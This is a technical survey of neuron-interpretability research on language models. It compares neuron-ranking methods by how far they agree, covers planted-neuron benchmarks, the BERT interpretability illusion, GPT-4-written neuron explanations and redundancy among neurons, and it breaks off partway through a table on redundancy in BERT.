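If the choice of ranking method can determine whether Spanish and French seem to share grammar neurons, researchers need a way to tell which method to trust. Nobody has a definitive list of the neurons that encode plural nouns in BERT, for example, so rankings can't be checked against a correct answer. In 2023, Fan and colleagues therefore compared six methods by how often they picked the same neurons. They hypothesised that neurons found by several methods are more informative than those found by only one. They used BERT, XLM-R and RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT. Each model has 12 layers, and a neuron in this study is one of the 768 hidden dimensions at a single layer.

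Two of the six methods were PROBELESS and GAUSSIAN. The other four were:

- IoU counts a neuron as "on" for a word if its activation exceeds a chosen percentile. The score is the Jaccard overlap between the words that turn the neuron on and the words that have the concept.
- Lasso trains a linear probe with an L1 penalty and ranks neurons by the size of their weights.
- Ridge does the same with an L2 penalty.
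- ElasticNet uses both penalties. It is the method that Antverg and Belinkov called LINEAR.

The concepts were 20 parts of speech, three semantic tags and ten tags for a word's place in a phrase. For each tag, the probes had to separate words with the tag from an equal number of words without it.

### Why probe accuracy was a poor judge

Fan and colleagues first tried the usual test, retraining a probe on the selected neurons. For parts of speech in BERT, the probe's accuracy was 0.95 with 30 neurons chosen by Ridge, the best result, and 0.81 with 30 random neurons. With 100 neurons, the accuracies were 0.98 for Ridge and 0.92 for the random set. Guessing would give about 0.50, so most of the improvement over guessing came from using 100 neurons, regardless of which ones.

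They concluded that the probe could learn the task by itself, and that the test favours rankings that also come from probes. The results only partly support these conclusions. Random neurons would also do well if information about parts of speech were spread redundantly across the layer, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish this from memorisation. Lasso's results also show little sign of favouritism, as it scored only one point higher than PROBELESS with 30 neurons and the same with 70 and 100.

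### Two measures of agreement

The first measure, AvgOverlap, is an average of Jaccard overlaps. If $S_i$ is the top-k set of method $i$ and there are $M$ methods,

$$\text{AvgOverlap}_i = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}$$

The second, NeuronVote, borrows from the Borda count, an election system in which voters rank the candidates. Each method gives points to the neurons in its top-k set, with more points for higher places. In a top-10 set, the first neuron gets nine points more than the tenth. The $k$ neurons with the most points form a joint list, $S_{\text{best}}$, and each method's score is its overlap with that list:

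$$\text{NeuronVote}_i = \frac{|S_i \cap S_{\text{best}}|}{|S_i \cup S_{\text{best}}|}$$

Fan and colleagues left each method out of the vote when they scored it. The order of neurons therefore affects the joint list, but the order within the list being scored makes no difference.

The table gives the results for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over layers 1, 6 and 12 and over sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. The middle column converts AvgOverlap into the approximate proportion of a method's top neurons that it shares with another method.

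| Method | AvgOverlap | Approximate share | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROBELESS | 0.269 | 42% | 0.532 |
| ElasticNet | 0.258 | 41% | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 39% | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 30% | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 27% | 0.365 |
| GAUSSIAN | 0.086 | 16% | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 4% | 0.021 |

The random score is what chance predicts for these set sizes, so every method agrees with the others more than expected by chance. NeuronVote scores are higher because the joint list collects the most popular neurons, so a method can overlap substantially with it while sharing few neurons with some of the other methods.

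Beyond this table, PROBELESS also had the highest NeuronVote score in 23 of the 27 combinations of three models, three layers and three concept groups. Ridge, which won on probe accuracy, came only fourth on AvgOverlap, so the two ways of judging a ranking give different best methods.

### Where the 60% comes from

The paper's abstract puts the agreement much higher, stating that the methods "share over 60% of their rankings" when they identify important neurons. Part of the difference is arithmetic. If two sets of equal size share a fraction $f$ of their neurons, their Jaccard overlap is

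$$J = \frac{f}{2-f}$$

so a share of 60% gives 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. But even 0.43 is well above the best AvgOverlap of 0.269.

The rest of the difference comes from the choice of pairs. Six methods form 15 pairs, and the text gives figures above 60% for only two of them. ElasticNet and Lasso shared up to 64%, and PROBELESS and ElasticNet shared 66% in layer 1. Both figures are for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the top 10 to 50 neurons. PROBELESS and Lasso shared 55%, PROBELESS and IoU never shared more than 30%, and Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method.

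It is not entirely clear whether these percentages are shares or Jaccard overlaps. Fan and colleagues define them as plain intersections but use the same symbol as for Jaccard overlap. They also report less than 3% for random neurons, which is closer to the Jaccard overlap expected by chance (2.0%) than to the expected share (3.9%). However, PROBELESS's AvgOverlap of 0.262 in layer 1 suggests that they are shares. If 66% and 55% were Jaccard overlaps, those two pairs alone would account for 0.242 of it, leaving PROBELESS's overlap with the other three methods barely above chance. Either way, the claim holds for two pairs but not for the six methods in general.

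The agreement between Lasso and ElasticNet is unsurprising, because ElasticNet is Lasso with an extra penalty. The agreement between PROBELESS and ElasticNet is more interesting, because PROBELESS compares averages while ElasticNet trains a classifier. It may partly reflect PROBELESS's bias towards neurons with large values. Penalised probes may share this bias because they can use such neurons with small weights.

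MeanSelect, a seventh method that Fan and colleagues proposed as a case study, gives a rough check on the effect of large values. It takes the difference between averages, as PROBELESS does, and divides it by the neuron's range of values on words with the concept, which removes most of the advantage of large-valued neurons. In the last layer of RoBERTa, MeanSelect's NeuronVote score was 0.328, compared with 0.580 for PROBELESS. MeanSelect scored lower than PROBELESS on both measures throughout RoBERTa and XLM-R, but in BERT it scored lower on NeuronVote and mostly higher on AvgOverlap. Large values may therefore explain some of the agreement in RoBERTa and XLM-R.

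### Less agreement in the last layer

Agreement fell in the last layer for the methods that use an L1 penalty. The table shows NeuronVote scores for parts of speech in layers 6 and 12.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROBELESS | 0.550 → 0.515 | 0.589 → 0.580 | 0.590 → 0.497 |
| ElasticNet | 0.544 → 0.391 | 0.495 → 0.380 | 0.531 → 0.373 |
| Lasso | 0.545 → 0.395 | 0.453 → 0.350 | 0.471 → 0.267 |
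| Ridge | 0.405 → 0.360 | 0.491 → 0.510 | 0.446 → 0.455 |

Most of ElasticNet's fall in BERT came between layer 11, where it scored 0.512, and layer 12, where it scored 0.391. Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons in the last layer are highly correlated, which suits Ridge's L2 penalty. They also see PROBELESS's steadiness as a sign that it is the most reliable method.

Correlated neurons could also explain the lower score. An L1 penalty can drop near-duplicates, so Lasso and PROBELESS may list different neurons that carry the same information. The lower score would then reflect redundancy in the layer and would be weak evidence that Lasso's neurons are worse.

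### Whether agreement means correctness

Fan and colleagues make a reasonable case for consensus. Search engineers combine the results of several algorithms by voting, and machine translation researchers have ranked systems similarly. Errors peculiar to one method should get few votes from the others. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods could skew the result, and their remedy is to include many different methods and inspect each pair for signs of a lobby. They also point out that PROBELESS and IoU overlap little, though both work directly from activations, so similar methods do not automatically raise each other's scores. They acknowledge that a method that found an entirely new set of neurons would score badly, but consider this case "more theoretical than practical".

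However, ElasticNet and Lasso raise each other's AvgOverlap. Where they share 64% of their neurons, this overlap adds at least 0.09 to each method's score, more than GAUSSIAN's entire score.

Methods can also agree because they share an error. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithfulness to Refusal* by deleting rows of a model's weight matrices, where each row computes one output number. In the attention blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, three simple scores based on the size of weights or activations picked similar rows, with an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 (chance would give 0.18). In the MLP blocks, the overlap was lower, at 0.44. For each score, the team deleted the 30% of rows rated least important across the whole model. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to about 140,000 with one of these scores and 360,000 with another, compared with 98 when they used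 integrated gradients to choose the rows.

The same experiments also provide evidence for voting. A Borda count that combined integrated gradients with another attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), reduced perplexity to 66, better than either method alone. But a ranking that prioritised rows that LRP chose and integrated gradients did not did better still, at 28. The rows on which the two methods disagreed therefore contained useful information that the vote had given less weight.

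PROBELESS won the consensus test but has a weakness that the voting did not reveal. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 formulas for scoring how well a concept describes a neuron. In one test they randomly removed half of a concept's labels, which should lower the score of a neuron that fits the full concept. The IoU score fell for 94% of neurons, but the difference between averages, the statistic behind PROBELESS, fell for only 60%. A random half of all dog pictures, for example, has about the same average activation as the full set, so removing the other half's labels barely changes the score.

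The part-of-speech data that Fan and colleagues used shows how this could affect a ranking. Its 40,137 words include 204 plural proper nouns, such as "Americans", and 3,021 other plural nouns. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 for plural proper nouns and 0 for all other words, while another has an activation of 1 for every plural noun and 0 for all other words. For the concept "plural proper noun", PROBELESS would score them 1 and 0.92, almost a tie. With a suitable threshold, IoU would score them 1 and 0.06.

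Oikarinen and colleagues tested neurons whose concepts were already known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They found that IoU separated correct from incorrect concepts better than the difference between averages did (0.81 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect). Their task was to find the concept that fits a given neuron. Ranking neurons for a given concept is the reverse task, so the result only partly applies. Still, IoU came near the bottom of the consensus table.

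GAUSSIAN scored lowest, although its ranking had beaten LINEAR's for small sets of neurons in Antverg and Belinkov's probing experiments. Fan and colleagues link the low score to the finding that GAUSSIAN memorises, but that finding was about the Gaussian probe, and a probe can memorise even when its ranking is good. GAUSSIAN should also overlap little with PROBELESS, because its greedy search skips duplicates.

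More recently, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the 348,160 MLP neurons of Google's Gemma 3 4B to predict whether the model would answer a question wrongly. On each of three datasets, an L1 probe selected four to ten neurons, and at most a quarter of them appeared in an equally long list from an L2 probe. The L1 neurons still predicted wrong answers on trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for random neurons from the same layers. Of the 22 L1 neurons, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the probe had left out, so the L2 list could differ without being wrong.

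The better method can also change with the length of the list. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared L1 probes with differences between averages on correlated concepts. The L1 probe chose better neurons for very short lists, but the difference between averages generally overtook it between five and ten neurons. Fan and colleagues used no set smaller than ten neurons.

Agreement between methods may not mean that they are correct. Fan and colleagues argue that nobody can write a definitive list of the correct neurons, because different sets of neurons can learn the same concept. If so, two methods can both be right and share no neurons. Agreement above chance suggests that a ranking has found something real in the data, but low agreement is weak evidence that it is wrong.

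### Planting the answer

Researchers still use agreement as a first check on new methods. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested a low-compute gradient score against MLP neurons that an earlier study had linked to arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B. The score recovered 17 of 28 neurons for addition and 14 of 15 for questions about weekdays. This is far more than chance would produce, but the 11 missing addition neurons could be errors in either the new score or the old list. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, call such comparisons circular as tests of correctness, because neither method provides an independent answer.

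One solution is to decide in advance where a model will store something. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, took sentences that their models had not seen in training, about things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they randomly chose a small share of the MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether five methods could find those neurons.

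The table shows the percentage of planted neurons that each method found in GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model. Chang and colleagues planted each sentence in 0.1% of the neurons, and each method selected 0.1%.

| Method | Planted neurons found |
|---|---|
| Hard Concrete (learned on-off mask) | 47.5% |
| Slimming (learned mask with an L1 penalty) | 35.4% |
| Zero ablation, one neuron at a time | 14.3% |
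| Integrated gradients | 13.8% |
| Size of activation times output weights | 7.5% |
| Random | 0.1% |

The two best methods learn which neurons they can remove while the model still reproduces the sentence, so they take combinations of neurons into account. The other three assess neurons individually. Those three would have had a majority in a vote among the five, although Chang and colleagues did not report how much the lists overlapped.

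Planted neurons are also an imperfect test of ranking methods. The model may not need every neuron that training was allowed to change. If so, a method that omits the unneeded ones gets an unfairly low score. Chang and colleagues found higher recall when they planted sentences in 0.1% of neurons than in 1%, which is consistent with this concern. Memorised sentences also differ from general concepts such as plural, and the benchmark did not include the probe rankings, IoU or PROBELESS.

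For LACUNA, the newer benchmark, Boglioni and colleagues planted the personal details of invented people in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They mixed these details with ordinary training text but let them change only preselected weights. They then tested methods for making the models forget the details. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method scored 0.515 at changing the preselected weights rather than others, where 0.5 is chance. A method given the right weights in advance scored 0.915. Yet the existing method removed the addresses from the model's answers almost as well as the method given the weights.

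## One BERT neuron read through different datasets

Unless researchers have planted information in a neuron, they have to work out what it does. They usually run many sentences through the model, sort them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look for a theme in the top ten or so. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the theme can change completely with the collection of sentences used. They called this an interpretability illusion because each collection on its own makes the neuron seem to have one clear meaning.

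### Three meanings for neuron 221

BERT puts a special marker in front of every sentence, and researchers often use the marker's vector in the final layer as a summary of the sentence. In this study, a neuron is one of that vector's 768 hidden dimensions. The team computed the vector for 624,712 sentences from four sources and examined each source separately: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. The table describes some of the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in three of the sources.

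| Source | Apparent theme | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | The meaning of a song | Questions about songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears |
| Wikipedia passages | Historical events, with the date first | Stadium talks in June 2006, an air battle in September 1940 |
| Novels | Someone takes out an object | A document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, a walkie-talkie from a coat |

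A researcher who had only the Quora questions could reasonably have called neuron 221 a song neuron.

To find out how common this was, the team repeated the exercise with randomly chosen neurons. Two people read each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern shared by at least three sentences. They knew the source of the sentences, but not whether they were reading the top ten or a random ten. The team also included random directions, which score a sentence by a random weighted sum of all 768 dimensions instead of a single dimension.

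| Sentences shown | Sets | Both readers saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns in the top ten sentences were mostly real, since random sentences produced far fewer. But neurons produced patterns no more often than random directions did, so a clear theme is no evidence that the model uses that neuron as a unit. This fits the theory that the hidden space has no privileged basis. However, the samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for neurons runs from about 61% to 91%, so the study could have missed a modest advantage over random directions.

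Random controls have also cast doubt on newer methods. Sparse autoencoders are trained add-ons that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

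Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have shown the same pattern in all four.

### Where the themes come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each source covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's source from its vector with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from different regions in different sources. When the team compared pairs of sources, the ranges of their top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all of one source's top ten activations were higher than the other's, so pooling the two sources would have shown only the higher one's theme.

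This explains why the themes differ. The team offers a second cause, local coherence, to explain why there are themes at all. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along a direction are often neighbours that would resemble each other anyway. To test this, the team compared the similarities among the top ten sentences with those between these sentences and their nearest neighbours in the full space. The two distributions overlapped more for sets with a pattern than for sets without one (0.026 against 0.010, p = 0.0004).

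Unusual sentences add to the effect. A single Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. Several neurons responded most strongly to nested quotation marks, which song questions tend to contain, so neuron 221's strong response to song questions may not be specific to that neuron. The illusion remained when the team removed the most distant 10% of questions, so outliers don't fully explain it.

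The third cause is the annotators. At least one of them saw a pattern in 52% of the random sets, and some reported nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A local concept is a cluster. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.
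- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. Moving along it brings more mathematics among Quora questions, for example, but not in novels.
- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it brings more sentences about mathematics.

The top ten sentences are a poor guide to which of these a neuron detects. Suppose a collection has 100,000 sentences, of which 500 are about songs. For neuron A, twenty similar questions about song meanings have the highest activations, and the other 480 song sentences are scattered evenly over the activation range. For neuron B, song sentences become steadily more common as activation rises. The table counts the song sentences in each fifth of the range (20,000 sentences).

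| Part of the range | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 96 | 20 |
| Second fifth | 96 | 60 |
| Middle fifth | 96 | 100 |
| Fourth fifth | 96 | 140 |
| Highest fifth | 116 | 180 |
| Top ten sentences | 10 | probably 0 |

Neuron A's top ten sentences are all about songs, but only 0.58% of the sentences in its highest fifth of activations are, compared with 0.5% overall. Neuron B's activation follows songs across its whole range, but they make up only 0.9% of its highest fifth, so its top ten will usually contain none. Someone reading only the top examples would therefore label A as the song neuron instead of B. In a collection without those twenty questions, A would also get a different label.

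To look for trends like neuron B's, the team took 915 words and other tokens that were common in all four sources. They divided each source into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. By chance, this would happen in 2 of the 120 possible orderings, or 1.7% of the time. In any single source, 23% to 30% of all neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four sources, and 1.6% showed one in the same direction in all four.

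So most trends were specific to particular datasets, and only about one in sixteen of the trends in a typical source held in the same direction in all four sources. This is still far more agreement than chance would produce. If the sources were unrelated, we would expect agreement in about 0.06% of pairs, given the single-source rates. BERT therefore has some global directions. The tokens with the most trends were quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "was", which suggests that the concepts shared across datasets are general, such as quoted speech or tense, and not topics such as songs.

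Even the strongest example in a large collection may use little of a neuron's range. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, searched for artificial inputs that would activate each of 924 BERT neurons as much as possible. These inputs reached an average activation of 42.5, whereas the best real word for each neuron reached 1.3, or 3% of that. However, the artificial inputs did not resemble any real word, so BERT may never use most of this range on ordinary text. The experiment also used single words, and whole sentences might produce higher activations.

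### Explanations written by GPT-4

Reading top examples by hand is slow. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated it by having GPT-4 explain all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

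OpenAI reported that most explanations scored poorly, but that more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. It warned that even these might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they described a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted the explanation, and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and checked whether those words fitted the explanation.

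The neuron activated on 64% of the words that fitted its explanation (the precision), and only 50% of the words that activated it fitted the explanation (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations did capture some of what these neurons responded to, but they missed about half of it.

The "days of the week" neuron shows both kinds of error. It responded to "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but not to "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed tended to appear without "on". Another neuron, which GPT-4 had linked to small or minor changes, responded about equally to big ones. Most of the other words that the explanations missed belonged to coherent but unrelated concepts, as one would expect from polysemantic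 neurons.

How could such explanations score 0.8 or more? The score used ten passages, five from the top of the neuron's range and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as "2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in 0.1% of passages, the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

so the error would go unnoticed 99.5% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed that this way of sampling is the problem. They made correct descriptions too broad by adding random inputs to the concept, which should lower the score. With ordinary random sampling, the correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons. When half the sample came from the top of the range, it fell for only 60%.

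### Whether the explained neurons affect the output

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects their explanations implied. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If certain neurons encode the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

The team grouped neurons whose explanations mentioned the same broad concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. They then swapped the values of a growing share of neurons, starting with those with the best GPT-4 scores. On most tasks, this changed the answer in the expected way about as often as swapping random neurons did. Swapping neurons for numbers worked better than swapping random ones, but much worse than swapping neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed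 these words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect.

This last comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because the team measured how closely neurons followed the words on the test sentences themselves. It still shows that activations can help find neurons that matter, if the text suits the task. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. Redundancy could be the reason, even if some of the explanations were correct, but using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

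### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron responds to several things, one remedy is to give it several descriptions. PRISM, a method from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025), takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's range, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and asks Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe each cluster.

To score a description, the team had Gemini write ten new passages that matched it. They then used AUROC to measure how well the neuron's activation separated these from 1,000 unrelated passages. The table gives the average scores for 60 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. "Shuffled" descriptions belong to other neurons.

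| Descriptions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 |
| Bills and colleagues, single description | 0.64 |
| Shuffled, best of five | 0.65 |
| Shuffled, average of five | 0.52 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the rise from 0.64 for the older method's single description to 0.85 for the best of PRISM's five, but part of it comes from having five attempts. The best of five shuffled descriptions scored 0.65. Comparing 0.85 with that score is fairer, and it shows that PRISM usually finds at least one good description. PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.65, though, which is almost no gain over the older method's 0.64. If a neuron really responded to all five concepts, the average should also have been high.

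PRISM takes its descriptions from a single collection of web pages. The test passages are new, but Gemini writes them to fit the description, so they can't show what else the neuron responds to in novels or code. They also can't show that a description is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all cats and the description is "black cat", every generated passage will activate it. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions depend on the collection, citing Bolukbasi and colleagues.

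Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) add a revision step in *NeuronScope*. Their system splits GPT-4o's first explanation of a neuron into separate conditions, groups the similar ones, and rewrites each group's description up to five times, using the description's score as feedback. In the layers they studied, MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had about five meanings on average, and those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B had between two and three.

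Revision raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. The unrevised version had just as many descriptions, so this gain measures only the benefit of revising them. Liu and colleagues pooled chatbot conversations and web pages. They did not write descriptions from one source and test them on the other, so a description could hold for conversations and fail for web pages without lowering the score much.

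### Neurons tied to one token

The illusion may not affect some neurons, because researchers can identify them without reading any text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models. These are MLP neurons whose output weights point in nearly the same direction as the vector for one token, such as "go", so activating the neuron makes the model more likely to produce that token. The weights are the same whichever dataset researchers use to examine the neuron, so the choice of sentences cannot have produced the link to the token.

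The choice of text still matters for working out when the neuron activates. Neo and colleagues searched 10,000 passages from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic papers, and kept up to 20 that most strongly activated each neuron. They reported the sources for 50 sets of passages, each set linked to a neuron and an attention head that helps activate it. Every set came from at least two parts of the Pile, and 46 came from three or more. This makes it less likely that one unusual source accounts for a set's whole theme.

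They also set the attention heads to zero. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on passages where the head had been activating the neuron than on other passages, although the drop was small. This supports the proposed link between head and neuron but does not test the neuron itself, because removing a head also affects other parts of the model.

*Flash Interpretability* (2025) tested neurons more directly, though informally, by holding them at high values in Llama 3.1 8B. With a neuron linked to "dog" held at a high value, the model always named dogs when asked about its favourite animal. A search for a "Dumbledore" neuron instead found one that made the model talk about wizards in general. These tests show what a neuron can make the model do, but not its effect at the values it normally takes.

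Neo and colleagues claim only that their approach "may avoid" the illusion. They looked only at each neuron's strongest activations, and acknowledge that these could still all come from one kind of text. They also studied MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis, whereas the BERT study examined hidden dimensions. A direct test would be to examine each next-token neuron separately in code, novels and academic papers, and check whether the same contexts activate it in all three.

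## Redundant neurons, from the sentiment neuron to BERT

A neuron can have the same meaning in every dataset and still be only one of many that encode the same information. Researchers can easily miss this, as the history of the "sentiment neuron" shows. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, in this case 4,096 numbers, each of which counts as a neuron here. It was trained only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character), without labels showing which reviews were positive.

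The team then ran labelled reviews through the model and trained a linear classifier on the final state of its memory. One neuron stood out for how much it contributed to the classifier. On IMDB film reviews, its values formed two separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A simple cut-off on this neuron's value classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons. Radford and colleagues took the small difference as a sign that the neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

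The neuron also influenced what the model wrote. Fixing its value at 1 made the model write positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 led to negative ones, although some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) did the opposite. They removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier on the other 4,095 neurons. The table gives its accuracy on four sets of reviews.

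| Neurons used | Stanford film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

On IMDB, adding the other neurons to the sentiment neuron improves accuracy by 0.8 points, and adding the sentiment neuron to the others improves it by 0.5. Radford and colleagues' argument for the sentiment neuron would therefore work equally well for the others. The sentiment neuron and the other neurons both contain the information, so a small gain from adding one to the other is weak evidence of how much the added one contains.

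Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford reviews, each with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Most of them beat the sentiment neuron. A classifier with 100 inputs has an advantage over one with a single input, but only about 24 of the 1,000 sets would have included the sentiment neuron by chance, so nearly all the classifiers that beat it must have used sentiment information from other neurons.

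These experiments removed the neuron from the classifier but left the language model intact. They show that other neurons encode sentiment, but not whether the model could write a convincing positive review without this one. The steering experiment is still good evidence that the neuron affects the model's output, but the claim that the model stores nearly all its information about sentiment in this neuron does not hold.

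The label "sentiment" may also be too broad. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford review, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The final memory state depends heavily on the last few words, so it may reflect the mood of the latest text better than that of the whole review.

According to *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a single direction in activation space mostly captures sentiment in later models. A direction can involve many neurons, and removing any one of them then leaves most of the direction intact.

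### Ranking two copies of a neuron

Copies can distort a ranking of neurons. Suppose neurons a and b always have identical values, and must have a total weight of 1 in a probe. Neuron c carries different information and must have a weight of 0.6. All three vary on the same scale, so the information in a and b matters more than the information in c.

As with the twins considered earlier, an L2 penalty splits the weight equally between a and b, while an L1 penalty allows any split. Ignoring the slight shrinkage that both penalties cause, the possible results include:

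| Penalty | Weights of a, b and c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | c first, a and b tied |
| L1, one solution | 1, 0, 0.6 | a, c, b |
| L1, another solution | 0, 1, 0.6 | b, c, a |

With L2, the less important information ranks first, while with L1 either copy can rank first or last, even though the model is the same. ElasticNet combines the two penalties and behaves like L2 for exact copies, because even a small L2 term gives an equal split of the weight the lowest penalty.

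PROBELESS avoids this problem but gives both copies full credit, so its two top-ranked neurons are a and b. A probe trained on that pair has only one piece of information, whereas a probe trained on a and c would have two.

Ablation can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a later layer adds a and b together, but its response cannot exceed 1, and c contributes separately:

$$\text{output} = \min(1,\ a+b) + 0.6\,c$$

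If all three neurons have the value 1, the output is 1.6. Setting only a or only b to zero leaves the output unchanged, while setting only c to zero lowers it to 1.0. Tested one at a time, a and b look useless and c looks essential. But setting a and b to zero together lowers the output to 0.6, a bigger drop than removing c causes.

The gradient is misleading in the same way, because the sum of a and b is already past the ceiling and both get an attribution score of zero. Integrated gradients does better if it raises the neurons' activations together. As a and b rise from 0 to 1, the output responds to them only during the first half of the path, so each gets a score of 0.5. These scores add up to the correct total for the pair, but c still ranks first with 0.6.

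Ablating every possible combination of neurons would reveal the redundancy. This is feasible for six neurons, such as those that help a recent model choose the word after "an", because they have only 63 combinations, but the 768 hidden dimensions of one BERT layer have about $10^{231}$. Researchers can instead test pairs that are likely to be redundant, as they have with some of the "knowledge neurons" said to store facts.

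### How much of BERT is redundant

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) looked for near-copies of neurons throughout two models, BERT and XLNet, another 2019 model of about the same size. A neuron was again one hidden dimension in one layer, and each model has 9,984 of them across 13 layers.

They first measured how strongly each pair of neurons was correlated and turned this into a distance:

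$$d(x,y) = 1 - |\text{corr}(x,y)|$$

Two neurons have a distance of 0 if they always rise and fall together or always move in opposite directions, since either can be worked out from the other. The clustering algorithm started with every neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the closest clusters, using the average distance between their members, until that distance exceeded a chosen limit. Dalvi and colleagues then kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained new classifiers on those neurons alone.

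They tested the result on 11 tasks. Four involved labelling words, for example with their parts of speech. The other seven involved judging sentences or pairs of sentences, for example deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The table gives the averages for BERT.

| Distance limit | Matching correlation | Neurons kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | – | 9,984 | 88.3% |
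| 0.1 | 0.9 | 8,072 | 88.3% |
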